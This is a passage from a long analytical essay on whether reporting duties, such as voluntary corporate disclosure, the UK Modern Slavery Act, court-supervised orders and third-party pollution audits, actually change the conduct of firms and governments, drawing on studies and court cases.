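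After joining, members gained on average about one more strength than non-members did over the same years, but also about half a concern more, so their ratings on costly matters got worse. The result held when the researchers compared members with firms of similar size, profits and industry, although the increase in concerns was smaller.

Companies may have joined because trouble was coming. Future members already had more concerns than other firms, and Berliner and Prakash interpret joining as an attempt to repair a reputation. A company whose labour disputes were getting worse might join the Compact and keep collecting concerns, which would make the Compact look responsible. To address this, Berliner and Prakash also predicted membership from how many firms in the same industry had joined at home and abroad, and found an even larger effect. That method fails if campaigners target a whole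 industry, since its firms would then both join and collect concerns. The safest conclusion is that filing unchecked reports did not make these companies better on the costly measures, though whether it made them worse is less certain.

### Reports that few people can use

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 can be used to test legally required reporting. Under section 54, a business with a turnover of £36 million or more must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken against slavery in its operations and supply chains. The law lets a company state that it has taken no steps. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it.

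Only 14 of the first 27 statements from FTSE 100 companies, Britain's largest listed firms, met all three requirements of the UK's Modern Slavery Act, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *At the Starting Line* (2016). Compliance among FTSE 100 companies later became high. Mai, Vourvachis and Grubnic (2023), in *The impact of the UK's Modern Slavery Act (2015) on the disclosure*, read these companies' disclosures from 2013 to 2019 and found that they disclosed more after the Act. The quality of disclosure also improved, but it stayed low throughout, and most of the disclosure was symbolic. Companies found it especially hard to say much about suppliers they did not control.

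Many smaller firms, which had less to fear from public attention, ignored the duty. The official *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* cited an estimate that over a third of eligible firms did not comply. It attributed non-compliance and poor statements partly to a lack of enforcement and penalties, and partly to confusion about what firms had to report. Personnel Today reported that a later review of 100 major companies found that most of their statements were fragmented and often contained boilerplate.

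These studies assess the statements, not the farms and factories where forced labour happens, so they cannot show whether the Act reduced slavery. A company might also have done more than it wrote down. But the studies found that readers could learn little from many of the statements, and readers who cannot tell diligent companies from idle ones have no basis for rewarding the diligent ones.

People can misread even clear figures. Baekgaard and Serritzlew gave 1,784 Danish citizens data on how often operations at two hospitals led to complications. Respondents correctly picked the better hospital when the labels were "A" and "B", but when the labels were "public" and "private", their existing opinions led many to misread the same kind of figures. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) describes both this experiment and reports by the Government Accountability Office, the US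 Congress's auditor, which found that only about a third of federal managers made much use of performance information.

Public agencies have reported on their performance for decades, so researchers can estimate the average effect. In *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (2016), Ed Gerrish pooled 2,188 estimates from 49 studies of systems that measure an agency's results and use them to manage it. According to the IBM Center, the average effect was positive but small, and measuring alone had a negligible effect. Systems that followed recommended practices were two to three times as effective as the average. These practices included training staff, getting leaders' support, tying measures to the agency's mission and letting agencies adopt the system voluntarily.

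The last of these may be partly due to selection. Van der Kolk's *7 observations from a literature review on performance measurement* also concludes, from twenty years of survey research, that much depends on how an organisation uses its measures. The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement* is more positive, finding that performance management systems can improve services and outcomes for the people who use them. These systems seem to work best across a whole field with enough comparable organisations, which fits Tomar's finding that factories reacted to figures about their peers.

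### Weak duties or reporting as such

Most of this evidence comes from reports that were voluntary or unchecked. CDP's questionnaire is voluntary, and a firm could drop an awkward target by not mentioning it again. The Global Compact did not verify its members' reports, and the Modern Slavery Act imposed a duty to report but was hardly enforced. These failures are evidence against weak duties, but they do not cancel out the falls in emissions and injuries that followed some mandatory disclosure laws. The American chemical industry's own programme began to show results after it added outside monitoring.

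Some of the weaknesses look easy to repair. Jiang and colleagues propose that firms should have to report every year on any target they announce, and publish the outcome on a fixed date, as they do with earnings. Under that rule, no firm could have lawfully dropped a target without explanation. The form of the report matters too. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a comparison by the human rights research group NomoGaia, found that most reports were weak in France and Norway, which gave companies wide freedom in how they reported on human rights. Germany made companies answer a fixed set of questions, which left less room for self-praise and produced more useful reports. Better reports would help readers judge progress, but would not by themselves penalize failure.

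Some evidence also suggests that scrutiny helps. In Jiang and colleagues' data, firms that received more media coverage about greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped them less. But targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Firms there may have been under more pressure and found it easier to stay silent than to admit failure. Or firms elsewhere may have claimed successes that nobody could check. Either way, a general disclosure law is a poor substitute for a duty to report on the particular promise.

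Sceptics can reply that reporting duties are weak because the governments and firms that help to write them will tend to accept only reports that place little burden on them. Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties applies equally here. Britain's experience is consistent with this. In October 2024 a House of Lords committee found companies' statements "inconsistent", according to the Ethical Trading Initiative's *ETI welcomes Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee's report*. In a press release reposted on Wired-Gov, the committee argued that the best laws elsewhere now require companies to look for slavery in their supply chains and act on it, and it recommended a single body to enforce labour standards.

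The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that the government's response contained no tangible commitment to carry out the recommendations, though officials planned to make the public register of statements more transparent. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, expected standard content for the statements (*Financial Regulation*, 2025). Ten years after Parliament passed the Act, ministers were still considering what companies should have to write. A court can avoid part of this problem because it can order a report from a party that would never have agreed to one.

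## The case for reports made to a court

A judge who orders a progress report can also act on it, and people who think reports work only under supervision give that power the most weight. If a ministry under a supervised order misses a deadline, the judge can summon an official to explain, set new dates, give more detailed instructions or, in the end, punish the ministry for contempt of court. By contrast, nobody has to ask why a firm dropped a target from a voluntary questionnaire.

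Abram Chayes had studied such judges before turning to treaties. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), he described how American judges oversaw the reform of schools and prisons for years after ruling against them, and negotiated the details with both sides. His later theory of treaties also relied on negotiation, but did not include a judge.

Roach and Budlender (2005), in *Mandatory Relief and Supervisory Jurisdiction*, explain when a judge's involvement matters. They adopt the American lawyer Chris Hansen's idea that governments break constitutional duties because they are inattentive, incompetent or intransigent. An inattentive government may need only a declaration of the law and a duty to report to the public. An incompetent one may need a timetable and someone to revise it when things go wrong, and an intransigent one may need the threat of punishment. Courts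 often cannot tell at the start which kind of government they are dealing with, and a series of reports is one way to find out.

### How a supervised order works

The details vary, but a full supervised order has seven steps. Most of the examples here come from American police departments. *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017* (Walker, 2022) reviews their consent decrees.

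1. The judge finds that the government has broken the law. A consent decree usually rests on investigators' published findings instead.
2. The government writes a plan, or the two sides negotiate one. Cleveland's police decree required every officer who used or saw force to write a report before the shift ended, and gave supervisors nine tasks at the scene.
3. At fixed dates, an official reports on progress by affidavit, a written statement under oath.
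4. A monitor checks the official account. In police cases this is a team of experts who publish their reports and also advise the department.
5. The judge holds a hearing, where the other side can bring its own evidence and question the officials.
6. The judge makes further orders if necessary. Canada's Supreme Court kept a case on Manitoba's English-only laws open for close to a decade, and issued several follow-up judgments on how much the province had to translate into French and by when.
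7. The judge releases the government. American police decrees nominally last five years, and the Justice Department has treated 95 per cent compliance as enough, but many run longer.

Many orders leave out some of these steps, most often the monitor. Related tools include British court rulings that have made ministers rewrite climate plans and the consent orders that American regulators place on firms.

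### Schools in Nova Scotia

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Doucet‑Boudreau v. Nova Scotia (Minister of Education)* (2003) concerned a provincial government's promise to build French-language schools. Canada's constitution entitles French-speaking minorities to publicly funded schools where there are enough pupils. Between 1997 and 1999 Nova Scotia announced new schools in three districts, but in September 1999 it put the projects on hold without having built any. The province did not dispute that it owed parents the schools, so the only real question at trial was when they would open.

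The trial judge, Justice LeBlanc, told the province to use its "best efforts" to provide the schools and programmes by dates between September 2000 and September 2001. He held several reporting hearings from July 2000 to March 2001. Before each hearing, an education official filed an affidavit on progress, which the other parties could contest and question. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the province had built the schools.

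The province had appealed only against the reporting hearings, and the judges who heard the appeals split almost evenly. One appeal judge thought the order had "got the job done, virtually on time". The four dissenting Supreme Court judges thought a construction deadline and the threat of contempt would have worked as well. The case doesn't show who was right, because the province faced the deadlines and the hearings at the same time. The hearings did spare parents from bringing a new application, perhaps before a judge who did not know the case, each time work seemed to slip. Delay mattered because each year more children grew up speaking English, and a district could lose its right to a school if too few French-speaking pupils remained. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the order by five votes to four and awarded the parents their full legal costs, including those of the hearings.

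By 2007 the province had 19 French-only schools, but the main difficulties had become the quality of teaching and the recruitment of pupils, according to Boudreau (2007), in *La mise en oeuvre des droits à l’instruction en français en Nouvelle-Écosse*. About 64 per cent of children starting kindergarten in these schools needed extra help with French. Some parents chose the local English school because it was newer and better equipped.

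Canadian judges have since used the tool sparingly. In 2020 the Supreme Court ordered more French-language schools in British Columbia but did not keep the case open, as the law firm BLG (2020) noted.

### South Africa, without supervision and with it

In *Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to let public hospitals use nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. A lower court had also required progress reports, but the Constitutional Court removed that requirement, saying the government had always obeyed its orders.

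The campaign group that brought the case then had to press provincial governments to comply. According to Roach and Budlender, Mpumalanga province made at best a token effort for six months, until the group applied for a contempt order. They think a significant number of babies may have caught HIV because of the delay. Budlender had been the campaign's lawyer, so this is partly an advocate's account, but a province that complies only after a contempt application seems unwilling. The case also suggests that a determined campaign group can do some of a supervising judge's work, though more slowly.

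Reports to a court can also fail. In 2013 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's social security agency had unlawfully awarded a contract to pay about 17 million social grants, such as pensions and child benefits. It ordered the agency to run a new tender and report on its progress. In 2015 the agency reported that it would instead take over the payments by the end of March 2017, and the court ended its supervision. During 2016 officials realised that they would miss the date but did not tell the court.

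Weeks before the unlawful contract was due to end, a human rights organisation called Black Sash brought the matter back to court. The court had to extend the contract for a year so that people would still get their grants. It now required affidavits every three months and appointed independent experts to evaluate the agency's work alongside the Auditor-General. The handover took six months longer than planned, but the contractor's role ended in September 2018. The agency had failed to do the same job when the court relied on the agency's own account. However, the near-collapse of the grant system had also become a national scandal, so verification was not the only thing that had changed.

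### Colombia and India

Around 1,150 family groups displaced by Colombia's civil war had asked for help, and officials had refused it or cut it short, citing lack of money, according to ESCR-Net's *T-025 of 2004*. In that year's ruling T-025, the country's Constitutional Court declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs" covering all displaced people. It found a wide gap between what laws and policies promised and what officials delivered, and it blamed weak institutions and too little funding, according to CESR's summary. Rodríguez-Garavito writes in *Judicial Activism and Forced Displacement* that the court left the choice of policy to the government but set deadlines and guidelines and checked whether officials met them.

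The government multiplied its spending on displaced people over the next few years, and most of them gained access to health care and primary schools. Housing and incomes improved far less. Writing on the court's displacement rulings, the American think tank Brookings (2016) credited the court with a significant effect on government policy. The court was still issuing follow-up decisions in 2020, according to ESCR-Net (2023). The government's victims' agency has a standing team to prepare its reports to the court. According to Unidad para las Víctimas' *State of unconstitutional affairs (ECI) and Strategy of overcoming (SUP-ECI)*, the same team must also design a way out of the unconstitutional situation. The team's long history of writing reports could be a sign of growing competence or of a routine that has replaced the goal, and the mixed results give a little support to both readings.

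India's Supreme Court began supervising food programmes in 2001, after campaigners complained that people were going hungry in a drought while government granaries were full. It turned eight government schemes into legal entitlements and gave states six months to start serving cooked lunches in government primary schools. In 2002 it appointed commissioners, who gathered evidence on states' progress and told the court which were falling behind. Most states missed the first deadline. The court repeated its orders, campaigners publicised the delays, and by the middle of the decade nearly all states were serving the meals.

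Abhijeet Singh, Albert Park and Stefan Dercon later found, in *School Meals as a Safety Net* (2014), that school lunches in Andhra Pradesh greatly improved the health of children whose families had suffered from drought. The evidence that this court-supervised programme reduced harm is unusually clear. A daily school lunch is also easy to define and count, unlike a decent income for a displaced family.

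### Police departments

Lawyers tend to write about cases that succeeded or failed dramatically, so famous rulings are a poor guide to the average order. American police departments allow a wider comparison. In 1994 Congress let the Justice Department sue police forces with a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. Up to 2017, according to Walker, the department investigated 69 agencies and reached settlements with 40. Half of the settlements were consent decrees, which a judge could enforce. The department sent some of the other agencies a "technical assistance letter", which recommends changes but is not binding.

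The criminologist Li Sian Goh compared deaths caused by police from 2000 to 2016 in more than 900 departments, 36 of which had faced some federal intervention. The data came from Fatal Encounters, a database that volunteers and researchers built from news stories and public records because official counts omit about half of these deaths.

| Intervention | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation opened | −27% |
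| Consent decree without a court-appointed monitor | No significant change |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | −29% |
| Technical assistance letter | +85% |

A fall of 29 per cent would mean about five deaths a year in a department that would otherwise have had seven. Goh found little evidence, however, that use-of-force decrees as a group reduced killings. Both results can be true if the decrees without monitors achieved little and pulled down the average, but the finding that monitors matter is then based on a subset of an already small group.

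Judges did not assign monitors at random. A city that accepts one may have a more serious problem or leaders who are keener to fix it. Deaths also fell nearly as much after investigations as under monitored decrees. The two figures overlap because some investigated departments later had monitors, but federal attention, rather than the reports, may have caused part of the improvement. Departments investigated after an unusually bad year would also tend to improve anyway. That alone would not explain why deaths rose in departments that received letters, since those had been investigated too. But the letters came mostly from the George W. Bush administration, and a few cities could account for the rise.

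The experiences of individual cities are consistent with Goh's comparison. The Justice Department sent letters to Miami and Cleveland in the early 2000s. Walker reports that abuse in both departments then worsened substantially, unless the first investigators had overlooked it, and the Justice Department returned years later to secure binding agreements. In Cincinnati, commanders denied the monitors data and ordered one of them out of police headquarters. The monitor told the court in 2005 that the department was in "material breach", and the judge made the agreement enforceable. A monitor who could only publish the complaint would have had much less effect.

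Court supervision does not guarantee quick compliance. In Albuquerque, the board responsible for reviewing police uses of force did not meet for nearly two years while the decree was in effect. Chicago's decree took effect in 2019, with a monitor who reports publicly twice a year. After five years, the monitor had found the police fully compliant with less than a tenth of its requirements. They had reached earlier stages on many more, such as writing a policy or completing training. A department can do both without changing how officers behave on the street, so the sceptics' worry about paperwork applies even under supervision.

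Walker's review finds that evaluations of police decrees are mostly favourable and that no evaluator has called a decree a complete failure. It also notes that nobody has evaluated all the main reforms in even one department. One comparison of 23 jurisdictions linked decrees to "modest reductions" in civil rights lawsuits, although only a fraction of police misconduct leads to such suits.

### Prisons

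Prison orders have a longer record. In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform*, Boylan and Mocan studied American states from 1951 to 2006. Federal judges placed the entire prison systems of 12 states under order between 1970 and 1985, over crowding, medical care, staffing and other conditions. Boylan and Mocan compared those states with the rest in a difference-in-differences design, with a separate time trend for each state and controls for factors such as income and age. They estimated one effect for years under order before 1980 and another for later years, when inmates had fewer lawyers and the orders became narrower. The table's figures for 1980 onward are sums of their coefficients and are approximate.

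| Outcome | Under order before 1980 | Under order from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating spending per prisoner | +27% | +16% |
| Deaths per prisoner | −20% | −1% |
| Prisoners per head of population | −12% | 0% |
| Cash welfare spending per head of population | −22% | −7% |

Before 1980, the court orders were associated with about six fewer prison deaths a year in an average state. States did not seem to do this by moving prisoners to local jails, since neither jail spending nor the number of jail inmates changed significantly. But the fall in deaths is less reliable than the other results, including the increase in prison spending. It lost statistical significance when Boylan and Mocan looked only at southern states, used another researcher's dates for the orders, or let the effect vary with the length of the order.

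The pattern over time supports the third view in one respect, which is that the number of years under supervision mattered less than who was pressing the case. In the 1970s, civil rights groups and the Justice Department backed the inmates. In the 1980s, the Justice Department stopped bringing new cases and changed sides in some old ones, legal aid shrank, and new judges were less sympathetic. State officials still answered to a judge, but the inmates' side produced less evidence. The data cannot distinguish this explanation from the other one, that states made the cheapest improvements first.

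The study also cannot isolate the effect of the progress reports, because the orders changed many things at once. A state that hired more guards may have done so because a judge told it to, rather than because it had to report the number.

### After the judge leaves

Supporters of court supervision hope that several years of reporting will build habits that outlast the order. Boylan and Mocan found no significant change in prison deaths, prisoner numbers or spending after courts released states from supervision. They concluded that the extra prison spending and the welfare cuts had become permanent.

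That is reassuring about budgets but not about deaths. Every release from supervision came after 1980, when the estimated effect on deaths was already close to zero, so there may have been no reduction in deaths left to reverse. The estimate for deaths after release is also very imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. However, Boylan and Mocan cite reports that Tennessee's prisons had fewer staff and more safety violations once supervision ended.

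School desegregation shows how progress can fade when court supervision ends. The US Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, but many southern school boards did very little until federal judges began to require plans, review them and oversee the results. *Brown Fades* (2012), by Sean Reardon and colleagues, compared more than 200 medium-sized and large districts released from court supervision between 1991 and 2009 with districts still under it. Segregation rose gradually in the released districts relative to the others, especially in the South and in elementary schools.

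Judges may have released the districts where local leaders most wanted to drop their plans, which would exaggerate the effect. But the rise was gradual, as one would expect if school boards redrew their attendance boundaries and ended busing a little at a time.

Police reforms have had mixed results after supervision ended. Soon after Pittsburgh's decree ended, the city elected a mayor hostile to it, and accountability slipped. In Cincinnati, a researcher found little or no backsliding six years after supervision ended, but by 2018 city leaders had abandoned the reform programme. Eight years after its release, Washington's police force still had sound policies on force, but it had weakened the rule that officers must report every use of force, and its investigations had become worse.

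New buildings and larger budgets seem to last better than practices that officials have to keep up every day. Nova Scotia's schools will stand even if no one reports on them to a court, but a rule about reporting force lasts only as long as commanders enforce it.

Court supervision also depends on a government willing to seek it. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop its cases against the Louisville and Minneapolis police forces. Both cities had signed proposed consent decrees in the final weeks of the Biden administration, but no judge had approved them. A change of government can therefore prevent supervision from starting. These cases don't show whether reforms survive the end of a decree, because the decrees never took effect. Minneapolis still had to answer to a state court under an agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, and Louisville's mayor announced a local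 plan with its own monitor. Chicago's decree exists because the Illinois attorney general sued when the first Trump administration would not.

### Cost and who counts it

Court supervision is expensive. Seattle had spent $32.5 million on its police decree by November 2017, and the monitor cost $1.1 million in 2015 alone. In Los Angeles, police spending per resident rose from $314 in 2001 to $374 in 2008, then fell to $317 in 2011, after the city bought equipment and record systems it had long neglected. Payments to settle civil rights suits there fell from $13.1 million in 2002 to $3.3 million in 2006. No one has systematically worked out whether the savings from decrees cover their costs.

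Many of the people who assess court supervision have a stake in the conclusion. Monitors earn fees while a decree lasts, and they also advise the judge on whether to end it. Some police chiefs praised their own decrees at a conference that Walker quotes, but they were describing reforms they ran. Police unions represent the officers who face discipline under the new rules, and Chicago's main union tried to join the city's case to oppose the decree. Think tanks often start with a settled position on federal power over local police. Figures from these sources may still be right, but a reader should check whether a report that emphasizes the monitor's fees also counts lawsuits avoided, and whether a favorable report on compliance is based on conduct or paperwork.

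### Whether judges should do this

The dissenters in the Nova Scotia case objected that a judge who holds hearings to hurry a government along is behaving like an opposition party. They also thought the order was too vague to be fair to the province. Judges have no training in building schools or running prisons, and they cannot see everything else a budget has to cover.

The majority answered that the judge had left the province nearly all the choices about how to build the schools. Roach and Budlender add that reporting can let a judge interfere less. A court that knows it will see the government's plan can give a general order and let officials work out the details, whereas a court with only one chance must either dictate the details or trust the government. They also note that contempt, the dissenters' preferred tool, is a poor response to incompetence or bad luck, since fining a ministry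 because of a construction strike, for example, would not get a school built.

A harder problem is that judges do not control the money. When courts ordered California to relieve its crowded prisons, the state assembly passed a bill for new buildings but provided no additional funds. When a state does pay, someone else may bear the cost. Revenue did not rise in the states that Boylan and Mocan studied, so the money for prisons came largely from cuts to cash payments for poor families, who, unlike the inmates, had no lawyer in court.

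### Side effects on crime

Some critics argue that close supervision makes police officers withdraw. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, in *Policing the Police* (2020), found that most federal investigations of police forces were followed by less crime. But in five cities where the investigation followed a notorious incident, including Chicago, Baltimore and Ferguson, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Chicago police had almost 90 per cent fewer contacts with civilians in the month after the investigation there began.

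Chicago also introduced a longer form for recording street stops around that time, which may explain some of the drop. Devi and Fryer studied investigations, which come before any decree. The Los Angeles decree seems to have had no such effect. Officers there told researchers that they now looked the other way, but pedestrian and vehicle stops rose by 39 per cent between 2002 and 2008, and arrests rose too.

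The most troubling result comes from court orders issued between 1970 and 1988 to relieve crowding in local jails. Boylan (2025), in *How Court Mitigation of Jail Overcrowding Affects Homicides*, found that jail populations fell by 21 per cent and homicide rates outside the jails rose by 15 per cent. Boylan points to recent research suggesting that places can jail fewer people without much effect on crime, and concludes that court orders may be a poor way to reform jails. The orders may have led officials to release people quickly instead of carefully. A progress report on crowding would have shown success because it would have covered the jail population but not homicides in the community.

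## Whether the reported improvement is real

A report that jail populations had fallen would have been accurate. In other cases the figure is false, or the report describes a new law that officials do not apply. People who trust public reporting tend to read a falling figure as better conduct. Sceptics suspect that the wording has improved instead, or that the harm has moved out of sight. Supporters of supervision want someone independent to check. A few researchers have done so by comparing what a party reported with evidence from other sources.

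### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on false reports comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to send a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules looked strict, since the board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a plant that sent no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

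Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors presumably did not take all the samples. The board assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the auditors' incentives. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and put a random half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

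- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

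Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. If plants had been aiming for that range to save money, the colleges would have found them there too.

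Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked for plants under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors cannot explain the change.

When the researchers measured both groups about six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters, which faced the board's harshest penalties. The board threatened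 closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

In the auditors' reports, pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher at plants under the new rules than at the others, because their auditors were hiding less of it. Anyone who had only those reports would have wrongly concluded that the rules increased pollution.

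The old audits looked like verification, but each plant controlled its auditor's pay and, through it, the evidence. Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of their four changes mattered most, although reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. They also cannot tell whether the gains would last, since the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator in the trial did punish heavy polluters. Where a regulator ignores reports, honest audits might not change what factories do.

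### Reported releases and measured air

No experiment of this kind exists for America's Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations EPA's monitors recorded. Firms reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentrations. The comparison is rough, since a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from it.

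Their other test used Benford's law, a pattern that appears in many sets of numbers that range widely in size. The chance that such a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 per cent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent start with 9. Where first digits in the monitors' readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, the plants' reports should have shown much the same pattern. For lead and nitric acid, they did not.

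People who invent or round numbers tend to break the pattern that Benford's law predicts, so the test can flag suspicious data, but it cannot tell fraud from a lazy estimate. Mistakes can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, looked into apparently dangerous emissions in the inventory and found that the alarming figures were wrong. Accuracy can also change over time. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law around a change in regulation and found signs that the lead figures had become more reliable. These findings do not show how much of the reported decline was real, but they are a reason to distrust large reported drops in chemicals that nobody else measures.

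### Laws that change before conduct does

A government can also report truthfully on a law that its officials ignore. In the working paper *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, Ma (2025) looks for this problem at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards. Two ILO committees monitor workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively, and they get their information in different ways.

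The Committee of Experts, made up of 20 jurists, reviews governments' reports on the conventions they have ratified. According to Ma, unions and employers have little say in those reports, because governments choose whom to consult and may consult nobody. The Committee on Freedom of Association, set up in 1951, instead acts on complaints from unions, employers' associations and international NGOs, including complaints against states that have not ratified any conventions. It asks the government to respond and publishes a report on the case.

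Ma's data cover 177 states from 1985 to 2012. The labour rights measure combines 37 possible violations, 21 in law and 16 in practice, which coders looked for in documents from the US State Department, the ILO and an international union federation.

Ma estimated the effect of the Committee of Experts by studying states that first came under its review when they ratified both main conventions on these rights. Only 23 states did so during the period. Ma compared them with similar states, using matched difference-in-differences, and found that their laws improved over the first few years but their treatment of workers showed no detectable change. Ma also tested whether a country's scores improved in the year after the complaints committee issued more reports on it, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends. With controls for wealth, trade, democracy and other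 factors, both law and practice improved.

The contrast fits the idea that a government's own report mostly covers its laws, while a union can describe who lost a job for organising. But the two estimates come from different methods. Ratifying a treaty does more than start a review, and some states may have changed their laws because they were joining. Complaints probably cluster in unusually bad years, so conditions might have recovered the next year without a report. The scores also draw partly on ILO documents. When Ma removed every violation that appeared only in those documents, the improvement in practice shrank and was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

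Ma ruled out one rival explanation, that complaints work because they arrive at inconvenient times rather than on a schedule. The Committee of Experts sometimes sends governments extra requests for information between regular reviews, and 1,651 such requests had little additional effect.

In 1999 Cambodia ratified both conventions, a few months after a trade deal linked its clothing exports to the United States with labour standards. The ILO drafted decrees on unions and bargaining for Cambodia, which by the mid-2000s had the most protective labour laws in its region. But violations continued, and in 2004 the ILO opened a case on a complaint alleging that two union leaders had been murdered.

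China had ratified neither convention when an international union federation complained about the killing of workers in the 1989 crackdown. Its government called the committee's requests unjustifiable but privately asked ILO staff how to respond. By the time the case closed in 1992, it had supplied the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. According to Ma, the list played a large part in the release of many of them. The releases were a change in conduct that a review of China's laws could not have produced, though the government kept its single official union system.

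### Emissions that move within a company

Displacement can occur even when reports are accurate and the law has force. Tomar's study of the American greenhouse gas programme left out power stations, which Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) examined in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. Another federal database already covered plants above and below the programme's 25,000-tonne threshold, so the researchers could follow both groups from 2004 to 2018. They measured each plant's emission rate, the tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity it generates.

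After the programme began, emission rates at reporting plants fell by 7 per cent relative to exempt ones. At plants owned by publicly traded companies, they fell by 10 per cent. But at companies with both reporting and exempt plants, emission rates at the exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent. In the study's published version, Yang and colleagues find no reduction across the firm as a whole.

For example, a hypothetical company generates 100,000 MWh a year at a plant that must report and 20,000 MWh at an exempt one, and both start at 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. The reporting plant then cuts its rate by 7 per cent, while the exempt plant's rate rises by either the lowest or the highest estimate. All figures in the table are tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

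| | Before | After, exempt plant up 25% | After, exempt plant up 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant | 80,000 | 74,400 | 74,400 |
| Exempt plant | 16,000 | 20,000 | 24,960 |
| Whole company | 96,000 | 94,400 | 99,360 |

The programme's website would show a 7 per cent fall in both cases, but the company's actual emissions fall by 1.7 per cent in one and rise by 3.5 per cent in the other.

The size of the plants matters a lot, however. If the reporting plant were ten times larger, it would save 56,000 tonnes, but the exempt plant could add only about 9,000 before it reached 25,000 tonnes and had to report too. The study's main measure is a rate, so its result for whole firms does not necessarily mean that their total tonnage stayed the same.

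Displacement to exempt plants would also inflate the 7 per cent estimate, because those plants are the comparison group. Cheap shale gas may have affected large and small power stations differently too, since coal plants are usually large. Muller (2024) concludes in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* that reporting rules should cover as much as possible.

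### Emissions that move to suppliers

A rule that covers a whole company can still leave out its suppliers. The British mandate of 2013 covers emissions from companies' own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2), but not from making the goods and services they buy (part of Scope 3). When the government consulted on the rule, supporters of including Scope 3 warned that companies might otherwise lower their reported emissions by outsourcing. Only 20 per cent of the companies, investors and trade associations that replied wanted it included, and ministers left it out because of the cost.

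*The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, a 2024 working paper by Deng, Hung and Wang, compared 321 British companies with 522 from elsewhere in Europe between 2008 and 2018. The British firms' Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell after the disclosure mandate, as earlier studies had found, but their Scope 3 emissions rose by 4.3 per cent relative to the other firms', and their total emissions barely changed.

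Very few companies published Scope 3 figures, so the researchers used a data provider's estimates, which tend to follow a firm's size and industry. They therefore also checked the suppliers' direct emissions. These emissions rose at foreign suppliers of the British firms but not at foreign suppliers of the comparison firms. They fell at suppliers in Britain, which were also subject to the mandate. The foreign increase was larger where the supplier had worked with the British customer for longer or operated in an industry with few other buyers.

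The British firms' cost of goods sold also rose, which fits outsourcing, but so did their sales, and a growing company buys more from its suppliers anyway. An earlier study of a narrower group of British companies found no change in Scope 3 emissions. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a cross-country conference paper by Tan, Luo and Su, reports that mandatory disclosure reduced Scope 3 emissions along with the others. The supplier data show that the British result is not just an artefact of estimation, but whether mandates generally push emissions abroad is still open.

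### Satellites over African oilfields

Oil companies often burn the gas that comes up with their oil, because pipelines to carry it away are expensive. This flaring releases carbon dioxide and pollutants that harm people nearby. Companies that join the World Bank's flaring initiative pledge to end routine flaring by 2030, and they report how much gas they flare. The World Bank's *Zero Routine Flaring by 2030 (ZRF) Initiative* estimates that its endorsers account for about 60 per cent of global flaring.

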